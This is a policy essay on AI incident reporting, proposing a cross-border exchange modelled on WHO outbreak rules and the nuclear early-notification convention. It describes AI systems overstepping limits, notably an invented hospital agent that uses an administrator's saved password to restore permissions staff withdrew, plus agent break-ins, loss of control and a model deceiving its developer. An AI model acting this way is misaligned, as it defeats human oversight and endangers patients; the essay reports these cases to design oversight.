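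Exempting small developers altogether would be risky. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 pointed out that small companies can build powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They wanted the law to apply based on how dangerous a model is rather than how large the company is. SB 53 spares smaller frontier developers any penalty. A law could instead require all frontier developers to report and penalize any that don't, with lower fines and a shorter form for the smaller ones.

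Deployers need even less paperwork. A dental practice that uses a chatbot to book appointments can't investigate the model behind it, but it can tell the supplier what happened and when. The supplier could then decide whether the event qualifies and file the report. The practice should also be able to report to the agency directly, in case the supplier chooses not to. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require companies that train frontier models to report incidents and place the lightest requirements on those that only use other companies' tools, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

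#### One incident, many forms

A single incident can trigger several reporting duties, as already happens in cybersecurity. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements in force for reporting cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. If an AI agent stole patients' records from a publicly traded hospital company, the company might have to notify the health department within 60 days and its investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material. State privacy laws could require more notices. The agent's developer might separately have to file reports in California and New York.

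Duplicate forms take staff away from stopping the incident and make it easier to miss a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by replacing the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A portal that accepted one report and forwarded it to every agency entitled to it would also help, while leaving existing laws in place.

Each agency will want its own questions on a shared portal's form, so a short form can soon become longer than any of the forms it replaced. A common first page with the basic facts, followed by questions only from the agencies that the incident concerns, would limit the form's length.

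Forwarding can also undo a safe harbour. A developer may write frankly to an office that has promised not to punish it, and the portal may then send the same report to a prosecutor who has not made that promise. The legal protection therefore has to bind everyone who receives the report, and the form should state, before the first question, who will be able to read the answers.

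## How incident reports could cross borders

A national portal can forward a report to every agency at home, but the people in danger may live abroad. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to a co-chair's speech in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Nearly nine in ten therefore came from two countries. Hospitals in Nairobi and Lisbon may depend on the same foreign model, but neither Kenya nor Portugal can send an inspector to its developer.

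A country can make reporting a condition of doing business there, as the EU does. This works for a large market, but a developer might stop serving a small country that fined it. This approach also works badly for unreleased models, like the one in the Medicare breach.

One government's decision can also affect users worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, citing national security. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without advance notice, according to the G7 Research Group. Governments abroad need warning of shutdowns that could disable software in places such as hospitals, as well as warning of dangerous models.

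### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the closest thing to a working model. They bind 196 countries and work in steps:

1. Each country names a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour.
2. When the country learns of an urgent event, it has 48 hours to assess it, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains.
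3. Officials answer four questions: whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it.
4. If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.
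5. If fewer than two are yes, it doesn't notify yet, but it reassesses when it learns more.
6. WHO shares information with other countries through a secure website.

*Global Public Health Security* lists four diseases that a country must report without going through the questions, even if there is only a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype.

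None of the questions is about what caused the event. Officials can call a cluster of pneumonia cases unusual before anyone has identified the virus, so they can send a warning before they finish investigating.

The regulations also let WHO act on rumours. It can ask a country about a press report, and the country should give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO needed this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when its staff found the first notice about the outbreak on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019. WHO asked China for information the next day and received details on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for more than a week before one of them published it on 11 January.

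A country that reports promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. A government that expects other countries to block its AI companies whenever it reports an incident will be tempted to delay.

The four questions also produce false alarms. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found that they are good at catching events of international concern but too broad to exclude other events. It judged this acceptable while countries send few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is worse than reading an unnecessary report. If the number of notifications grew, it proposed tightening the definitions of "serious" and "unusual" and training the officials who apply them.

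### How countries report nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments responded by agreeing the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the convention among other existing treaties and describes it as requiring immediate notification when an accident may affect radiological safety in other countries.

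The country where the accident happened warns the countries the accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then whatever would help others protect their people, such as the likely cause, the weather and radiation measurements. Contact points must be available around the clock. The country can mark some details as confidential.

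Countries grade the severity of their own nuclear and radiological events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, mainly to help the public understand them. The scale runs from 0 (no safety significance) to 7 (major accident), and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. It also covers near misses, since an event that hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if enough layers of protection failed.

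Japan's experience in 2011 shows why countries shouldn't wait for a severity rating before warning others. Japan was in contact with the IAEA on 11 March, the day a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. It rated the accident at level 4 the next day and level 5 on 18 March. It gave the final rating, level 7, only on 12 April, which would have been a month too late to start handing out iodine tablets.

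The convention still depends on a country admitting that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the country responsible could also have argued that it didn't have to notify others. Other countries could at least detect the cloud, whereas an AI developer's internal incident may leave no trace outside the company until the model attacks somebody.

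### A design for a UN exchange

The UN's advisers wanted countries to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents, but member states left this out of the dialogue they created. If they restored it, merely inviting governments to share would probably bring in very little information. The health and nuclear reporting systems suggest what else would be needed.

| Part | Health or nuclear precedent | Version for AI |
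|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four questions, plus diseases that countries always report | Four adapted questions, plus events that countries always report |
| National contact point | An office that answers at any hour | The national computer emergency team or AI institute, with a duty officer |
| Form | Time, place and nature first, details later | One page: what happened, where, which model and version, whether it has stopped, what others should do |
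| Severity scale | Levels 0 to 7, separate from the warning | Five levels, provisional at first |
| Secure channel | WHO's closed website for member countries | A closed site, plus a telephone line for emergencies |
| Onward sharing | Countries can mark nuclear details as confidential | A label on each item saying who may receive it |

Finding a contact point should be the easiest part, because many countries have a computer emergency team that already exchanges warnings with others through networks such as FIRST. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of such a network and joint exercises involving AI when it rates countries' readiness to share information about AI risks. Developers need contact points too. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) suggests naming one at each company and one at the government agency, with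 a 24-hour emergency line like the US nuclear regulator's.

#### The four questions, adapted

For AI, the questions could be:

1. Is the harm serious, or would it be if the event happened again?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected, for example because the failure isn't on the developer's public list?
3. Is the same failure likely to cause harm in another country?
4. Is another government likely to block the system, or the developer to withdraw it, in a way that would disrupt users abroad?

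The third question has to be about the failure, not the model. If it asked only whether people in other countries use the model, the answer for any popular chatbot would always be yes, and one more yes would trigger a notification. Suppose that officials mistakenly answer yes to each of the four questions for 20% of harmless events, independently of their other answers. About 18% of harmless events would then get at least two yeses. If the third answer were always yes, the share would be 49%.

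*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists three events that should always be escalated internationally, just as countries must always report a case of smallpox to the World Health Organization: a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the copying of model weights out of a developer's systems, and a developer's loss of control over a model. In each case there may be little time to act, and the developer that sees the event can't see the harm that follows. The list should also include an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system abroad, since the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

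Their list is one of eight criteria in a test of whether an incident needs an international response, deserves only an alert, or should be discarded. Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten cases. They found that five needed a response, including a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, and two deserved an alert. They discarded the other three. One of these was the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which they considered the chatbot a missed chance to detect the danger rather than a cause of it. They chose the cases and applied the test themselves, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently, so officials from several countries should try it before anyone adopts it.

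The most awkward case for Gomez and colleagues was psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 of its weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no start or end date and crosses every border, so a test designed for single events would be triggered either permanently or never. They borrow a solution from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. If 0.07% were the normal level, for example, a rise to 0.1% could trigger a notification. Developers would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do.

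#### Grading and sharing

Like the nuclear scale, the AI severity scale should grade an event after the warning has gone out, and should let a harmless event score above zero if several safeguards failed. The AI scale also needs a way to combine different kinds of harm. In the Gomez test, sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, even though regulators treated the episode as severe.

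Computer security teams already use a colour code called the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far recipients may share information. Red information is only for the people who receive it, amber is for their organisation and the clients who need it, green is for the wider security community, and clear is for anyone. An AI notification could use different colours for different parts. Advice to switch off a feature would be marked clear, and the instructions that made an agent misbehave would be marked red. The victim should always be told about the incident, whatever the colour.

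A voluntary exchange also has to give countries a reason to take part. Basic warnings should go to every country, including those that never report, because withholding them would hurt patients rather than governments. The exchange could reserve technical details and help with investigations for countries that send reports and respect the labels.

### An invented incident

The following case is fictional and only illustrates how the design would work.

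A Dutch company sells hospitals an agent that orders medicines and runs on a Canadian developer's model. The developer updates the model on Friday 26 February 2027. On Monday 1 March, pharmacists in Nairobi discover that the agent has cancelled their insulin orders as duplicates. They withdraw its permission to change orders, but it finds an administrator's saved password and restores the permission. Four patients miss doses and recover.

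The hospital calls Kenya's contact point, where an official works through the questions on Tuesday.

| Question | Answer on Tuesday | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, or would be if repeated? | Yes | Missing insulin can kill, and another hospital may notice too late |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | The agent overrode the staff, which isn't on the developer's list of known failures |
| Same failure likely abroad? | Unknown | Kenya doesn't know who else uses the agent |
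| Blocking or withdrawal likely to disrupt others? | Unknown | No other government has heard of the problem |

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notification, so Kenya has until Wednesday to notify the exchange. It sends the one-page form on Tuesday evening. The exchange's duty officer calls the Canadian contact point, which calls the developer. By Wednesday afternoon, the developer and the Dutch company have established that 212 hospitals in 14 countries use the updated version.

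The exchange warns all 14 that evening. It names the product and version, describes the cancelled orders, and tells hospitals to change administrator passwords *before* withdrawing the agent's permissions. It doesn't explain how the agent found the password. Two hospitals in Portugal find they have the same problem. On Thursday the developer gives hospitals a day's notice, so they can prepare to order by hand if the change goes wrong, and then restores the previous version.

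Kenya provisionally grades the incident at level 2. A month later, a Portuguese inquiry links a patient's death to a missed dose and the grade rises to 4, but no hospital has had to wait for the higher grade.

The plan is weakest at the call to Canada. The victims were in Kenya, but only the companies could supply the customer list. If the developer refused to answer and Canadian law didn't require it to, the exchange could warn everyone that Kenya had seen a problem, but not tell them which hospitals were at risk. International sharing therefore can't replace national reporting duties, particularly in the countries where developers are based.

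### What exists already

Common vocabulary is the most developed part of cross-border reporting. The OECD has published definitions and a form that countries could adopt without negotiating their own. It also runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) describes the framework as a long questionnaire that covers, among other things, companies' safety and security incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part, according to WAM's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). A questionnaire can show how a company handles incidents in general, but it comes much too late to warn a hospital about a specific incident.

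#### The G7 and other groups of governments

G7 leaders discussed incident sharing at Évian, France, in June 2026. Their published text asked the group's cyber experts to "enhance information sharing" as appropriate, which is a weak commitment. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers discussed how to share information and report quickly when a cyberattack involves advanced AI, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Such a channel would cover the Medicare breach if it counted a break-in by an AI agent as an attack even when no human intended one.

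A wider group has formed outside the G7. On 21 September, 22 leaders signed a call led by Finland and Norway, asking governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents and to explore a new institution under the UN, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, and France joined later. At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small, voluntary pilot. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong wants to include near misses that existing rules don't cover.

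Support for international incident reporting is growing faster than the systems needed to carry it out. In October, about 400 scientists asked for an international body with a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). In Paris in November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

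#### AI institutes and companies

Ten governments launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the network's mission statement covers research, testing, guidance and wider participation. The statement doesn't mention incidents, but the institutes have the technical staff to understand them and already test models together. Australia's institute is a member, so if OpenAI had told an American counterpart about the Medicare breach, that counterpart could have alerted the Australian institute.

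Developers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Engineers at rival companies can use technical details that would mean little to a foreign ministry. But the forum's members are all developers, and it gives hospitals and governments no right to be told. Anthropic searched its own test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026, which suggests that private sharing hadn't been enough to prompt the search.

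#### China's rules

China already has fast reporting deadlines, though mostly for cybersecurity. Under national rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have four hours. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to report illegal content they discover. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese network would probably fall under the cybersecurity rules, and a chatbot that produced banned political material under the 2023 rules. A model that deceived its developer in a test might fall under neither.

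GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes the requirement to report serious incidents rapidly as one of several things China has in common with California and New York. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that the EU code's graduated deadlines serve many of the goals in Chinese frameworks. But Chinese reports go to Chinese authorities, so a one-hour deadline in Shanghai doesn't help a user in Jakarta unless someone passes the report on.

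### What stands in the way

#### Secrecy and military AI

Governments are reluctant to reveal weaknesses in their own systems, and they may want to study a powerful attack before they warn anyone else. A treaty can't remove that temptation, but it can make staying silent riskier. It can let the exchange accept reports from victims, researchers and companies, and then ask the government concerned for an explanation, as WHO does with rumours of outbreaks.

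Military AI is outside the UN dialogue's mandate. This would exclude a battlefield system, but it is less clear what happens when a military agent damages a civilian hospital's network or when armed forces use a faulty commercial model. The nuclear convention handles a similar problem by letting countries voluntarily report accidents involving weapons. An AI exchange could accept a notice that describes the effect on civilians and the remedy without identifying the military system. For anything more sensitive, governments will probably rely on private understandings like the one Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November 2026 on keeping humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included that understanding.

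#### The United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI risks. The sentence announcing the channel, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for either side to report one. Trump expressed reservations the same weekend, saying "I'm not looking to open it up" and explaining that America was ahead, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026).

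The US and Chinese governments may not have many incident reports to share. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in a Slovenian newspaper, points out that no US federal law makes developers report safety incidents, while China has strong powers over its companies but divides those powers among several agencies. A White House working group has since called reporting a national security duty, although UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no stated penalty for companies that fail to report. The US government is receiving some information, however. Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website.

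In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a U.S.-China channel for agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. Their model is a maritime agreement under which the two militaries meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It suspended a hotline at the same time and agreed to restore it only in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could also be suspended during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

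Starting small still seems worthwhile. Tsinghua CISS, a think tank in Beijing, considers misuse by criminals and other non-state groups the most promising area, because both governments would be victims. A report that a gang is using a stolen model reveals little about either country's best technology.

#### Commercial secrets and recipes for attack

Companies worry that a report sent to 100 governments will reach their competitors, but most warnings don't need to include trade secrets. In the invented case, Portugal's hospitals needed a version number and an instruction about passwords, not the training data. When investigators need more, the developer could show it to one trusted institute, which would share only its conclusions.

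Details that help attackers are a harder problem, because the same information can warn one reader and show another how to cause harm. If a particular phrase makes a popular model explain how to grow a pathogen, only developers should receive the phrase, since they can test for it, while governments get a general warning. The risk grows with the number of recipients, which is a good reason to limit who gets the full reports even if the warnings go everywhere.

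Domestic law can also block a report that everyone is willing to send. California's rules on sharing developers' incident reports name state and federal bodies but no foreign governments, so the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would probably have to send a warning to Australia through the federal government. A short amendment could allow Cal OES to warn an affected country directly.

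### Who should host the exchange

The argument for reporting incidents through the UN is that no other body includes every country. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. People in those countries would use the same models and be harmed by them, and a fault may appear there first, especially in languages that developers test least. The IAEA's history is also somewhat encouraging. The agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states expanded them over time, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

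The UN is slow, partly because it seeks consensus. Its dialogue on AI is also fragile, because its current mandate allows for only one more meeting, according to participants in a discussion that Brookings summarised. A yearly conference also can't respond to urgent incidents as they happen.

The OECD and the G7 could start sooner because the OECD already has the definitions, the reporting form and a working relationship with the main Western developers. The United States belongs to both groups, and its membership matters more than the number of members because most reports would concern American models. However, China belongs to neither, and the OECD has no African members. Countries that only receive warnings and have no say in what triggers them have little reason to trust the system or contribute to it.

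A bilateral link between the United States and China would connect the two governments with the most to report, and could handle matters that neither would share with 190 others. It would exclude every other country, and would last only as long as relations between the two did. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if there are no agencies able to assess models and follow up.

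The best starting point is probably a pilot like Singapore's, using the OECD's form and a duty desk at one of the larger AI institutes. Britain's institute has a budget of nearly $90 million, according to Delo, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart. Any country that appointed a contact point and accepted the sharing rules could join, whatever its alliances. From the beginning, the UN would pass basic warnings to every member state and help poorer countries staff their contact points. It could take over the desk later if the pilot worked and member states agreed to pay for it. The United States and China could use the same one-page form on their own channel, so that nobody would have to rewrite a warning before they released it.
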